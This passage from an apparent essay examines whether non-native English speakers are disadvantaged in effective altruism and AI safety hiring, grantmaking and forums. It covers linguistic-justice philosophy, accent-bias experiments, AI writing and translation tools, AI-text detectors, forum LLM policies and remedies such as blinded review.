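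Levin's argument is strongest for a public spokesperson. A person who debates policy on American television has to answer hostile questions quickly and choose words that a journalist can't easily twist. Fluency is a large part of that job, and a spokesperson keeps benefiting from better English well beyond the level a researcher needs. The same organisation might still need someone else to speak to journalists in Paris or Seoul.

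Accent is a harder question. A spokesperson can't do the job if viewers can't understand them. But if viewers understand every word and still think less of someone for sounding foreign, that person may persuade fewer people. Under the performance test, the audience's prejudice would then count as a reason not to hire them. An organisation might decide that winning a vote on AI regulation matters more than being fair to one applicant, but it would be rejecting them because of that prejudice rather than a lack of skill. It should also check that the problem exists, because the finding that listeners find speakers with foreign accents less believable has often failed to replicate.

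Interviewers don't necessarily make these distinctions between jobs, and the meta-analyses of accent experiments disagree about whether they do.

### Does an English-speaking leadership miss ideas?

Pham expects a team with several native languages to see possibilities that a team of native English speakers would miss. If this is right, interviewers who score candidates one at a time could overlook part of what a non-native speaker adds. Pham's reasons range from a bold claim about language and thought to a more ordinary one about experience.

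One bold claim is that people think differently because they speak different languages. Pham quoted the psychologist Lera Boroditsky, who said that human minds had invented "not one cognitive universe, but 7,000". Linguistic relativity is the term philosophers and linguists use for the idea that language influences thought. According to *Linguistic Relativity and Its Relation to Analytic Philosophy*, popularised versions of the idea have circulated for decades and pushed an otherwise fruitful debate towards extremes.

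Finocchiaro and Perrine give examples of a milder effect, in which a language makes some ideas easier to notice. The Japanese word for "I" depends on things like the speaker's gender, age and status. Someone translating Descartes into Japanese therefore struggles to express the idea of a self with no place in society, which an English speaker may not think to question. Chinese has separate words for a reason that causes something and a reason that justifies it, whereas English uses "reason" for both.

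Each of these distinctions took only a sentence or two of English to explain, so English speakers can understand such ideas even if they may be slower to notice them. Psychologists have found that language affects tasks such as telling apart similar colours, but that is far from showing that a grantmaker's native language changes which charities they support. And if language does guide thought, hiring a Japanese speaker who works in English all day might not bring in much Japanese thinking unless the organisation lets people draft and argue in Japanese.

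The ordinary claim that people who grew up in different places know different things is much easier to believe. Someone from Zurich may know how selective a Swiss programme is, and someone from Jakarta may know which ministry really decides a policy.

English speakers can overlook work in other languages. Finocchiaro and Perrine describe a study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues of 93 articles from 12 leading English-language philosophy journals in 2016. Only one of the 3,556 citations was to work published in another language in the previous 16 years. In a sample of Chinese-language philosophy, 51% of citations were to work originally written in Chinese, 31% in English and 17% in other languages. It is hard to believe that only one recent publication in all the other languages was worth citing, and Finocchiaro and Perrine think it much more likely that the philosophers couldn't or wouldn't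 read them. The difference doesn't prove, however, that the neglected work was good.

Such knowledge doesn't depend strictly on a person's first language. A native English speaker from Delhi may know far more about Indian politics than a Dane, and an American who reads Chinese can follow AI safety research from Beijing. A German who went to Oxford at eighteen and stayed in Britain may know little about German institutions. Schliesser's *On Philosophical Translator-Advocates and Linguistic Injustice* (2018) treats language as a barrier that keeps out ideas and people, and proposes that some philosophers specialise in bringing ideas across it. If an organisation mainly wants knowledge from other countries, it should look for people who have that knowledge, whatever their first language.

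Pham also pointed to six dimensions of national culture associated with the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which include individualism and how readily people accept inequalities of power. Pham concluded that a movement with fewer languages has fewer worldviews. But countries' scores on these dimensions are national averages, so they are a poor guide to any one person, and people who join effective altruism are unlikely to be typical of their countries. The scheme also compares countries rather than languages, though Brazil and Portugal share a language and Switzerland has several. Asking the movement's members about their values, and comparing native with non-native speakers, would be a better way to find out whether it is missing worldviews.

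Even then, different values wouldn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Nobody seems to have tested whether grantmaking teams with several native languages choose better projects.

### What do native speakers owe everyone else?

A job requirement can be reasonable even when the circumstances behind it are unfair. Philosophers have long debated whether native speakers owe something to people who learn their language.

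The best-known account is *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), by the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. Van Parijs welcomes the spread of English because people need a cheap way to organise across borders, including against injustice, but he thinks its dominance is arguably unjust in three ways. Native speakers benefit from other people's efforts to learn English without paying for them. They also get better opportunities because their language has become more valuable. Finally, giving one language a privileged place fails to show equal respect for people who identify with other languages.

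The first complaint treats a common language as a public good, like a lighthouse that any ship can use. In *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride*, Van Parijs proposes that people should share the burden of learning it in proportion to how much they benefit. Suppose 1,000 native speakers and 1,000 learners gain equally from being able to talk to one another, and each learner studies for 1,000 hours, a million hours in total. Each group should then bear half the burden, so each native speaker would owe the learners the equivalent of 500 hours.

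Van Parijs considers taxing native speakers to subsidise language learning, but places more hope in learners taking what they can from the web for free as compensation. Much of effective altruism's writing is already free online, so people learning English get some of this compensation, though native speakers can read it for free too.

Harb's *On the Permissibility of Free-Riding on the Global Lingua Franca* (2021) objects that enjoying a public good for free is unfair only if people produced it by cooperating. Finocchiaro and Perrine illustrate the objection with a man who pays for Netflix only because he wants to watch films himself. His son-in-law does nothing unfair by using the subscription without paying. Most people likewise learn English for their own reasons, such as a better job.

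Finocchiaro and Perrine reply that philosophy journals have publicly committed to serving the whole world, which arguably makes English part of a shared project. Their reply may fit effective altruism better than philosophy, since the movement has common goals and its members often describe their work as a joint effort. But a Brazilian who learned English at school to get a job in a bank didn't learn it for the movement, so native speakers in the movement owe non-native speakers something at most for the extra English it requires.

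Van Parijs (2020) doesn't think organisations should stop using English. *Linguistic Injustice for the Sake of Greater Social Justice* rejects Esperanto and translating earphones as unrealistic and accepts some linguistic injustice for the sake of cooperating on larger problems. This is close to Levin's view that the work comes first, but Van Parijs still wants institutions to reduce the injustice where they can.

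Chiesa and Galeotti (2018), in *Linguistic Justice and Analytic Philosophy*, are more sceptical of the complaint. They argue that being worse off than a native-speaking colleague isn't an injustice in itself, provided people have their basic civil, political and social rights. They worry more that bias against non-native speakers may discourage students from entering the field, which keeps the number of non-native speakers low. They call this a structural injustice because no one is clearly to blame. If something similar happens in effective altruism, Levin's personal remedies wouldn't address it, because courtesy between colleagues doesn't help people who never apply.

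Finocchiaro and Perrine go furthest in challenging native speakers' authority over good English. They want journals to stop asking reviewers whether a paper is "readable", because the question encourages reviewers to favour a native style. They even have doubts about free editing for non-native authors, since it implies that native speakers should set the standard. They also don't expect much from simply appointing more non-native editors, because the most fanatical defender of idiomatic English they know is a non-native speaker.

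In *Copyediting and Philosophy, Part 3* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher and copyeditor Malcolm Keating gives a practical reason for editors to keep helping authors with standard English. He argues that changing a journal's instructions won't remove readers' prejudices. Most journals would probably reject an academic paper in perfect Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, so an editor who puts it into standard English helps its author get read. Imbrišević defends the standard itself, arguing that communication would be less efficient without the native speaker as "an ideal and a guide".

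Keating's argument is convincing for an author who needs to publish this year, but it gives journals and funders no reason to keep preferences they could change. Imbrišević's argument is a stronger case for shared rules of grammar and meaning than for native idiom. Finocchiaro and Perrine are right that a reviewer can understand "discuss about the problem", but some readability faults do matter, such as a sentence with two possible meanings. A funder could ask assessors to mark the passages they couldn't understand and let the applicant explain them, without scoring the style.

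## Are AI writing and translation tools removing the advantage?

AI tools have probably removed a good part of native speakers' advantage in written English, but they help much less in interviews, meetings and conference conversations. The tools have also made readers suspicious of polished prose, and some of that suspicion falls on non-native speakers who used AI only to correct their English.

One commenter under Pham's post thought that good English was losing value because ChatGPT could edit non-native speakers' posts. Another answered that ChatGPT couldn't help in an interview or a one-on-one conference meeting, where people form much of their impression of someone. In a later comment, someone predicted that AI would soon help there through earpieces that translate, summarise and suggest replies during a conversation.

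### Live translation

Part of that prediction has come true. In October 2026 Google extended speech translation in Google Meet, its video-call service, to 63 languages (Google, 2026). Participants turn it on for themselves, and the software detects which language someone is speaking and translates it in audio and captions (Steele, *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages*, 2026). On 2 December Google began rolling out a newer version with a delay of less than two seconds, according to ケータイ Watch's *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026). *Zoom launches live voice translation, with Arabic coming in late 2026* (Cabral, 2026) reports a similar service in English, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish. Van Parijs's 2020 dismissal of translating earphones as unrealistic already looks dated.

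But live translation is most useful to people who share no language. Someone applying for a grantmaking job in London usually speaks good English already and has subtler problems, such as missing a reference or taking a moment too long to find a word. If they spoke French in the interview and had a synthetic voice translate, the interviewer might reasonably wonder how they would manage in the office. In group discussions, people often reply within a fraction of a second, so a two-second translation delay will often mean that someone else has already spoken.

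Captions may help more, because non-native speakers can read them while listening and so less often need to ask people to slow down or repeat themselves.

Software can also change accents, and Taveras and colleagues used it on their short recordings. Using it in a live interview might remove the accent penalty, but the candidate's new colleagues would hear the real accent once the job began. Nobody seems to have tested whether accent software, captions or live translation changes who gets hired.

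### Who publishes more with AI?

The evidence on writing is much better, because researchers can count scientific papers. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from three large repositories, dated January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that authors post online without waiting for journal review.

To find out who was using AI, the team had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT. They measured how often each word appeared in the human and AI versions, then estimated what mixture of the two best matched each later abstract. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if the estimated AI share was above 10%, and treated an author's first such paper as the start of their AI use. They then compared how many papers these authors posted each month before and after that point with the monthly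 output of similar authors whose papers never crossed the threshold.

Authors posted considerably more after they started using AI. The table shows the increase relative to authors who didn't appear to use it.

| Repository | All AI users | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly physics, mathematics and computer science | 36.2% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
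| Biology | 52.9% | 89.3% | between 23.7% and 46.2% |
| Social sciences, law and humanities | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

The increase was largest among the authors most likely to be non-native English speakers, but names and workplaces are only a crude guide to first language.

The increases may also overstate AI's effect. An author who posts more papers has more chances to post one that the method flags, and people may start using AI just when they have a lot to write up. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that users chose to use AI and that the timing may be connected to their productivity. Their main analysis also leaves out the core AI fields, such as machine learning, to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the results, so it probably excludes most technical AI safety papers.

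*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to the full text of more than two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The 2021 figures predate ChatGPT, so the method evidently mistakes some human sentences for AI-generated ones. This error matters less for the trend. The AI share grew faster in countries where people's English was weaker, rising by 10.2 percentage points in papers from China but only 3.5 in papers from the Netherlands.

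Scientists whose use of AI grew most also tended to publish slightly more than others, and this link was stronger in non-English-speaking countries. Liu and colleagues describe this as a modest narrowing of the gap in output. Dutch and German members of effective altruism probably gain less from AI editing than Chinese biologists do, because their English is usually already good.

A change in one journal suggests that AI might also leave non-native English-speaking researchers with fewer useful contacts. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch, 2026) examined all 109,393 research articles that *PLOS ONE* published from 2019 to 2025. It classified authors by where they worked. Articles led by authors outside English-speaking countries used to be 728 words shorter on average than the others, and that gap shrank by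 39%. But the share of these articles with a co-author in an English-speaking country fell from 17.8% to 12.2%.

If those co-authors had mainly been correcting the English, their colleagues' papers suffered little without them, but the colleagues may have lost someone who could recommend them for a job in London or Boston. But it is far from certain that AI caused the fall. The share had already dropped during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, and tensions between the United States and China have made collaboration harder. The mix of lead authors also changed between 2022 and 2025, as the number of articles led by authors in Asia rose by about half and the number led by authors in English-speaking countries fell by about a quarter.

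### A study that found the opposite

*Large Language Models in Academia* (Kwon and Yang, 2025) covers 218,723 papers produced between 2019 and 2024 by 4,582 computer scientists at 194 top American universities. Output rose by about 8% after language models became available, and junior researchers gained more than senior ones. But native English speakers' output grew more than non-native speakers', so the gap between them widened.

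Both results can be right, partly because the samples are so different. Non-native speakers with posts at leading American universities have written papers in English for years, and many have native-speaking students and co-authors who can check their prose, so AI editing saves them less work than it saves a biologist in Osaka.

The studies also measured different things. Kusumegi and colleagues compared people who used AI with people who apparently didn't, while Kwon and Yang compared the output of native and non-native speakers as groups. A group's output depends on how many of its members use AI as well as how much it helps them. If 60% of native speakers used AI and wrote 10% more papers, while 30% of non-native speakers used it and wrote 15% more, native speakers' total output would rise by 6% and non-native speakers' by 4.5%, even though AI helped each non-native user more. Nobody knows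 whether this happened at American universities, but Liu and colleagues' figures on biomedical papers suggest that non-native speakers generally use AI more than native speakers do.

Comparing groups before and after 2022 also picks up anything else that changed more for one group than the other, such as visa problems or a surge in funding for some branches of computer science. Detecting AI in individual abstracts may miss some native speakers who used it, because native speakers may be better at removing the phrases that give AI away, as Safari and Babaei (2026) point out in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*. Counting them as non-users could make the benefit to native speakers look smaller than it was.

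The study of American computer scientists looks at people more like those who compete for technical AI safety jobs in the United States. It gives little reason to expect that AI writing tools alone will close a gap among researchers already near the top. The preprint study is more relevant to people trying to enter the field from Asia.

Nobody appears to have done a similar study of forum posts, grant applications or policy memos. The main difficulty for philosophers who aren't native English speakers was speaking up at events, and a tool that edits drafts doesn't help with that.

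### When everyone's prose is polished

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing is becoming a worse guide to quality. They scored each abstract for complexity with a standard formula:

complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about −43. One with 30 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about −7, and the higher score means it is more complex. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so a high score doesn't mean the writing is clear or correct.

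Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference if they showed no detectable AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, a setting closer to AI safety, showed the same reversal. Long words used to be weak evidence that the author had mastered a difficult subject. Now that anyone can produce them in seconds, they may disguise a lack of substance.

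Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may therefore rely more on who the authors are and where they work. They did not measure whether this happens, but grantmakers and employers have the same reason to do it.

Non-native speakers could lose from this even if AI made everyone's English equally good. In an invented example, a funder receives applications from 100 strong native speakers, 100 strong non-native speakers and 200 weak applicants. Before AI, 80 of the strong native speakers, 50 of the strong non-native speakers and 40 of the weak applicants write polished applications. If the funder shortlists the polished applications, 76% of the shortlist is strong, with 1.6 strong native speakers for every strong non-native speaker.

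With AI, 95 people in each strong group and 180 of the weak applicants write polished applications. Only 51% of the polished applications now come from strong applicants, so choosing by polish is hardly better than picking at random. The funder therefore shortlists people with a reference from someone it knows. If 40 of the strong native speakers have one and only 20 of the strong non-native speakers do, the ratio of strong native to strong non-native speakers on the shortlist rises to two to one. It would fall to one to one if the funder instead used a test of the work itself that both groups passed equally often.

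AI may also be making people's work more alike. Safari and Babaei measured how much the titles and abstracts of 13,847 information systems articles differed from those of the most similar recent papers. Before 2023, articles from outside English-speaking countries were more unusual by about 0.2 standard deviations, but that gap then shrank by 0.18. Safari and Babaei couldn't observe who used AI, and an unusual abstract doesn't necessarily contain an unusual idea. But if AI editing leads people to frame problems in standard ways, it could remove some of the variety that Pham hoped non-native speakers would bring.

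The tools also don't work equally well in every language. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes a Burmese doctoral student who uses ChatGPT to help write a dissertation in English and had to defend this to a sceptical committee. The student found that ChatGPT didn't work well enough in Burmese to read the Burmese scholarship the dissertation draws on.

### Mistaking people for machines

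Teachers, editors and forum moderators now use software to detect AI-written text, and early versions were unfair to non-native speakers. In 2023, researchers tested seven detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors misclassified more than half of the essays as AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, 2025).

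This is probably because many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI. Language models tend to use likely words, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers simplified the American children's essays, the detectors flagged more of them. When they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer, so at the time non-native speakers could use AI to avoid being accused of using it.

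Later evidence is mixed. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that its tool treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only in texts under 300 words. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and many application answers are shorter than 300 words.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available AI-text detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, using the records of an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. Any flag on a manuscript from before ChatGPT was almost certainly a mistake. One detector flagged none of these manuscripts, another flagged all of them, and the rest fell in between.

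Professional human editing also changed the results, lowering one detector's error rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raising another's from 19.9% to 27.3%. If a non-native speaker pays for a human editor, their writing may therefore look more or less machine-generated, depending on the detector. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether the detectors are biased against non-native speakers. It also didn't include Pangram, the detector that MATS ran on its applications.

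Even an accurate AI detector can mislead readers about who did the thinking. If someone thinks through an argument, drafts it in clumsy English and has ChatGPT rewrite every sentence, the detector will correctly flag the wording as AI-generated.

### What the forums allow

The effective altruism forum also uses Pangram to detect AI writing. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) at first required authors to disclose substantial AI writing at the top of a post. Since July 2026 the forum has instead scanned every post and labelled it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or left it unlabelled. The moderators say Pangram is "remarkably accurate" in their experience, and they have set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors can dispute a label.

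The policy specifically recommends that non-native speakers use AI to find grammatical mistakes, which they then correct themselves. The policy also allows them to have AI redraft a whole post. But such a post could get the same label as one that AI generated from a few bullet points, and some readers have said they probably wouldn't read a post if AI wrote half the words. Tremlett confirmed that the first version of the policy was partly meant to make using AI for final drafts slightly more burdensome. That burden falls more heavily on people who find it hard to write the final draft in English.

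Commenters were sympathetic but disagreed about what would help. One thought that labelling AI-assisted posts protected non-native speakers, because readers who notice unexplained AI wording tend to assume a post is spam. Another would rather read someone's own thoughts with a few grammatical errors than a version in which AI had mixed in ideas that weren't theirs.

LessWrong, the forum where many AI safety researchers publish, is stricter. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (March 2026) requires authors to put any text that AI wrote or substantially edited in a marked block. Text that AI only lightly edited doesn't need one. The site automatically rejects a post if the text outside those blocks scores too high on its AI detector. The moderators' main reason is that readers want to know what the author believes, and AI editing often changes the meaning of a sentence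 in ways the author doesn't notice.

First-time users face something closer to a complete ban. The moderators advise people who aren't fluent in English to write in their own language and ask AI for a word-for-word translation, which usually doesn't set off the detector. This exception suits beginners in English better than people who work in English every day and may not know the technical terms in their first language.

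Established authors have an easier time getting AI-assisted writing accepted. A well-known AI safety researcher commented that they often dictate a draft, have AI rewrite it in their own style and then edit the result. Moderators assured them that their existing posts were fine. Another moderator would mainly trust AI-assisted writing from people who had written several popular posts, or obviously could. That is understandable for volunteers and staff who handle many bad submissions, but it is also an example of what Kusumegi and colleagues predicted, which is that readers who can't judge people by their prose will judge them by their reputation, which newcomers don't have yet.

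One non-native speaker had a comment removed under LessWrong's earlier rules after asking AI to check the grammar and phrasing. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, they describe writing a draft, running it through AI and taking out anything that sounds "too smooth", sometimes putting their own non-native phrasing back in. They can't easily tell which of the AI's changes sound artificial because they lack a native speaker's feel for English, which is why they were using AI.

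A professional editor replied that AI prose put them off much more than slightly broken English did, and suggested asking AI to correct only typing errors. Another reader thought the rules were unfair, whether or not they were justified, because people instinctively take broken English as a sign of less intelligent thought. In a separate discussion, a moderator accepted that AI may have helped non-native speakers more than native speakers, but thought an exemption would be impossible to enforce and argued that, at worst, non-native speakers were back where they had been before AI. A second non-native speaker in that discussion didn't share the complaint and was willing to risk a few mistakes.

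Job applicants have less guidance on using AI than forum users do. A moderator has confirmed that the effective altruism forum's policy covers job advertisements, so readers may learn how much of an advertisement AI wrote. But employers in effective altruism and AI safety don't seem to share a rule on how much AI help is acceptable in an application, so applicants have to guess how each one will react. MATS couldn't tell whether its reviewers had marked people down for sounding like AI. A cautious non-native speaker might leave mistakes in an application rather than use AI to fix them, although the experiment with economics papers suggests that reviewers reward clearer writing.

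## What have organisations tried, and what worked?

The best-tested remedy is hiding authors' names from reviewers. At one ecology journal, this removed the advantage that authors had if they came from countries where people speak English well. A short warning about accent bias just before an interview probably helps too. The most visible spending by effective altruism's main funder has been on translation, and nobody seems to have checked whether that helped any non-native speaker get an influential job.

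### Counting native speakers on the staff

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities to donors and makes grants, asks its staff every year whether English is their first language and publishes the answers as a chart. ACE reported that 15 of its 17 staff and 4 of its 10 board members took part in the 2024 survey, and that these respondents were born in ten countries. In a group of 19, one person changes the result by about five percentage points, and most of the board didn't answer.

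*2025 Diversity Survey Results* (2025), from Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), describes a plan to use the survey answers in an audit of bias in ACE's charity evaluations and grants. ACE wanted to improve the process especially where differences of language or culture are prominent. The audit could reveal more than a staff count because it concerns who gets money. For example, ACE could ask outside assessors to rescore 50 old applications after an editor had corrected the English. ACE doesn't appear to have published any findings from the audit.

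Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, reports that several people who answered its first staff survey wanted it to ask about first language. Its *Results of our 2026 staff diversity survey* (2026) gives figures on race, gender and sexuality for 15 of the charity's 18 staff, but none on language.

### Translating the movement's ideas

In 2018 Ben Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued on the forum that most translation should wait because first impressions are hard to correct. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours mainly advised readers to earn a lot and donate it, although it had said many times that this usually wasn't the best option. Translators can also pick words with unwanted meanings. An early Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology.

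Todd instead suggested finding a few people who knew both the local culture and effective altruism, and building a group of about 100 members through personal contact. The group could then test written material before publication. Community members with experience in Germany and Switzerland agreed. German publishers had released two introductory books, but most of the advanced material was still in English. Journalists also kept quoting the philosopher Peter Singer's views on infanticide.

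Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, decided to go ahead with translation. In *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program*, it accepted the need for caution in politically sensitive languages but saw little reason to delay translating into French, Spanish or Japanese. It compared a translator to a miniature copy of the author, with the advantage of knowing which one article in ten or a hundred turned out best. By then Todd was also more in favour of expansion, but still preferred to build a local team first.

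The funder made about 40 translation grants totalling roughly $950,000. In a small Portuguese pilot, an intern compared translations without knowing who had produced them, and found that the best professional work was about as good as the best work by bilingual members of the movement. A funder can therefore probably hire professionals and have a member check the result. In November 2023 the funder stopped making grants to part-time translators because its team had too little time to manage them, and invited applications from people who would work on translation full-time.

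EA Forum's *Translation* lists other projects, including an unofficial Spanish version of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future. One member spent about ten hours a week for three months on German translations, found proofreading the slowest part, and had not yet published the results properly.

Open Philanthropy announced how many grants it had made, but not how many people read the translations or joined the movement because of them. It also acknowledged that readers who don't speak English may struggle to act on their interest because of where the jobs and events are. Even readers who agree with the translated articles could still need good English to work for a funder.

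Successful translation could make native speakers' overrepresentation among leaders look worse. Suppose it brought in enough new members to reduce native speakers from 50% to 40% of the membership, while 76% of leaders were still native speakers. Native speakers' share of leaders would then rise from 1.5 to 1.9 times their share of members. Translation would have opened the movement to more people without giving non-native speakers a larger share of its influential jobs.

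National groups and courses in local languages may do more to give non-native English speakers influence, because they need people to run them. An organiser who teaches in Portuguese and chooses Brazilian speakers has some influence without using much English, at least until the group needs money from abroad. There is no good evidence on how often such organisers later become grantmakers or directors.

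### Hiding the authors' names

In a trial from 2019 to 2022, the journal *Functional Ecology* decided at random whether reviewers would see the authors' names on each of the 3,739 papers it received. It sent 1,432 of these out for review. Fox (2023), a former executive editor of the journal who helped run the trial, describes the results in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*.

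*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* reports that papers from countries with high English proficiency did much better than other papers when reviewers knew who the authors were, but the two groups did about equally well when reviewers didn't know. Papers from countries with lower proficiency fared about the same either way, so hiding names removed a bonus for papers from high-proficiency countries. If a funder with a fixed budget hid applicants' names, any places the favoured group lost would go to others, so non-native speakers could gain even if their own scores didn't change.

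The trial compared countries, not individual native and non-native speakers, and countries with good English also tend to be rich. Fox suspects that reviewers expect better work from prestigious places. The reviewers still saw everyone's prose, so if they had marked down imperfect English heavily, the gap should have remained. But the journal rejected more than 60% of papers before review, and those may have included the worst-written ones.

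In the ecology trial, hiding names had no effect on differences between men and women. MATS also saw no clear change by gender after it introduced partly blinded review, but the trial suggests that little can be inferred from this about how blinding affects applicants from other countries.

Blinding worked even though reviewers often guessed who the authors were. About 60% knew or suspected who had written an anonymised paper, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. Reviewers were also more willing to review anonymous papers, which cut the average time to a decision by about 3.5 days. The British Ecological Society, which publishes the journal, decided to make blinding compulsory at all its journals. Fox argues that optional blinding would achieve little, because authors from rich countries are less likely to choose it.

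Blinding is still uncommon. *Understanding author choices in the current conservation publishing landscape* cites a finding that only 15.9% of 541 biological science journals offered or required it.

Grantmakers need to see an applicant's record, because it is often a good reason to fund them, but they could score the plan first without seeing a name. AI safety is a small field, so they would recognise many applicants anyway, though probably fewer of the newcomers whom hiding names is meant to help.

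### Warning interviewers about accents

In *Accent Bias in Britain* (2020), Levon, Sharma and colleagues tested five ways to reduce accent bias. They asked 480 members of the British public to rate three candidates for a junior job at a law firm. One candidate had the traditional prestige accent, Received Pronunciation, and the others had accents associated with working-class speakers in London and the south-east.

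Before listening to the candidates, one group read that accent bias exists. A second promised to ignore accents, a third committed to objective criteria, a fourth learned that they would have to justify their ratings, and a fifth read about the benefits of diversity. A sixth group received no instructions. Telling people about the bias reduced it most consistently. The other methods reduced it only for some listeners or some candidates, and none of the five made it worse.

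The warning is about 80 words long and costs almost nothing to use, since Accent Bias in Britain's *Reducing bias through training* provides wording that any employer can paste into an interview form. But all the candidates were native speakers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning helps when an interviewer struggles to understand a foreign accent. Roessel and colleagues gave a similar warning in Germany, where the accents were foreign, and it had only a borderline effect. Listeners in Britain also rated the candidates straight after reading the warning, whereas an interviewer might do a training course months before meeting candidates.

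Levon and colleagues found that 61 lawyers and recruiters at leading law firms could tell good answers from slightly worse ones whatever the speaker's accent. Their scores closely matched those of other lawyers who had only read the answers. The researchers think professionalism and diversity training explain this, but they had no comparison group of untrained lawyers. An accent may simply be easier to ignore when you know what a good answer contains.

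Sixty-one people are also too few to rule out a moderate bias. In a larger body of research, Schulte and colleagues found no sign that human resources managers resist accent bias better than other people. Some of the lawyers gave very low scores to good answers in the two working-class accents, and one such interviewer on a panel of two could be enough to get a candidate rejected.

Given the lawyers' results, a funder could reasonably write down what a good answer should include before interviewing anyone, then ask every candidate the same questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether this narrows the gap between native and non-native speakers at these organisations.

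### Making speakers easier to understand

*Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* found that after ten trials, listeners needed no more effort to follow non-native speech than native speech. They also rated speakers as more competent as the speech became easier to follow. A few minutes of unscored conversation at the start of an interview might therefore be worthwhile, although the researchers say others need to repeat the experiment with more speakers.

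The evidence on subtitles is mixed. Dragojevic (2019), in *Extending the fluency principle*, concluded from experiments with a Mandarin-accented speaker that making speech easier to process improves listeners' attitudes. But in the first experiment in *Investigating the relationship between comprehensibility and social evaluation*, subtitles made Korean speakers easier to understand without making listeners think better of them.

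Inaccurate subtitles can do harm. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) describes an experiment in which 207 people in the United States watched short clips of Indian entrepreneurs giving talks. The researchers used AI to give the same speaker either an American or an Indian accent. Each person saw one clip with accurate subtitles and one with mistakes. The mistakes came from Google Meet, which made about 31 errors per 100 words and was the least accurate of the seven services the researchers tried.

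| Speaker's rating out of 5 | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |

Viewers marked speakers down for errors in the subtitles, by about the same amount for both accents. In real calls, however, automatic subtitles make more errors with some accents than others, so some speakers would be marked down more often. Every clip had subtitles, so the experiment can't show whether having none would be better. An employer who wants to use automatic subtitles in interviews should at least test them on a few accents first.

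Candidates can also try to change how they speak, as Gogloza did before the evaluation. There is little good evidence that lessons work. *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Address Accent-Related Communication Problems in Healthcare* found 26 studies of accent and communication training lasting from one session to two semesters, but only one had a control group.

### Applications in any language

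Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) does more to accommodate other languages than most funders are likely to. According to its *Apply for Movement Grants Funding*, applicants can answer the first form, which takes 15 to 20 minutes, in any language, and ACE translates it with AI. Successful applicants can also send financial documents in any language, and ACE will pay for professional translation if necessary. In an earlier round, it asked for those documents in English.

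Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) lets applicants use AI to help them write, provided they disclose how. It says it doesn't automatically penalise them, though it finds that AI-generated applications tend to be less detailed, relevant and accurate. According to its *Culture Survey*, ACE also surveys the staff of charities it evaluates and translates the questions on request. This should help it hear from employees who might otherwise have to rely on an English-speaking director to speak for them.

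About 40% of ACE's applicants pass the first stage and 10% get a grant. ACE doesn't appear to publish separate rates for people who apply in other languages. If 40% of English applications and 30% of translated ones passed, ACE would need about 360 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the cause might be poor translation or weaker projects rather than bias.

Employers have less reason to accept applications in Vietnamese if the job involves working in English all day. Gogloza suggests that they first consider whether a job requires native or fluent English. Gogloza also suggests that employers subsidise language lessons, and that organisations that assess people or award grants give non-native speakers more time in interviews and when preparing written material.

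Employers can easily give applicants an extra half-hour on a written test. This is sensible unless the job requires fast writing, because the extra time would then hide a real difference between applicants. Sending interview questions in advance would also help people who need longer to find the right words, but would make it harder to test how well someone thinks without preparation. No organisation in effective altruism or AI safety seems to have published a comparison of who gets hired with and without either change.

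In *Multilingualism in EA*, an Indian member in Australia asked whether people should feel free to write on the movement's forums in languages such as Tamil and Hindi. Someone replied that AI translation was a good reason to let people use whichever language best expressed their thoughts, but still recommended learning English to anyone who wanted to do as much good as possible. That seems right, because translation can help people contribute ideas, but they will still need English for most of the influential jobs.

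### Asking native speakers to adapt

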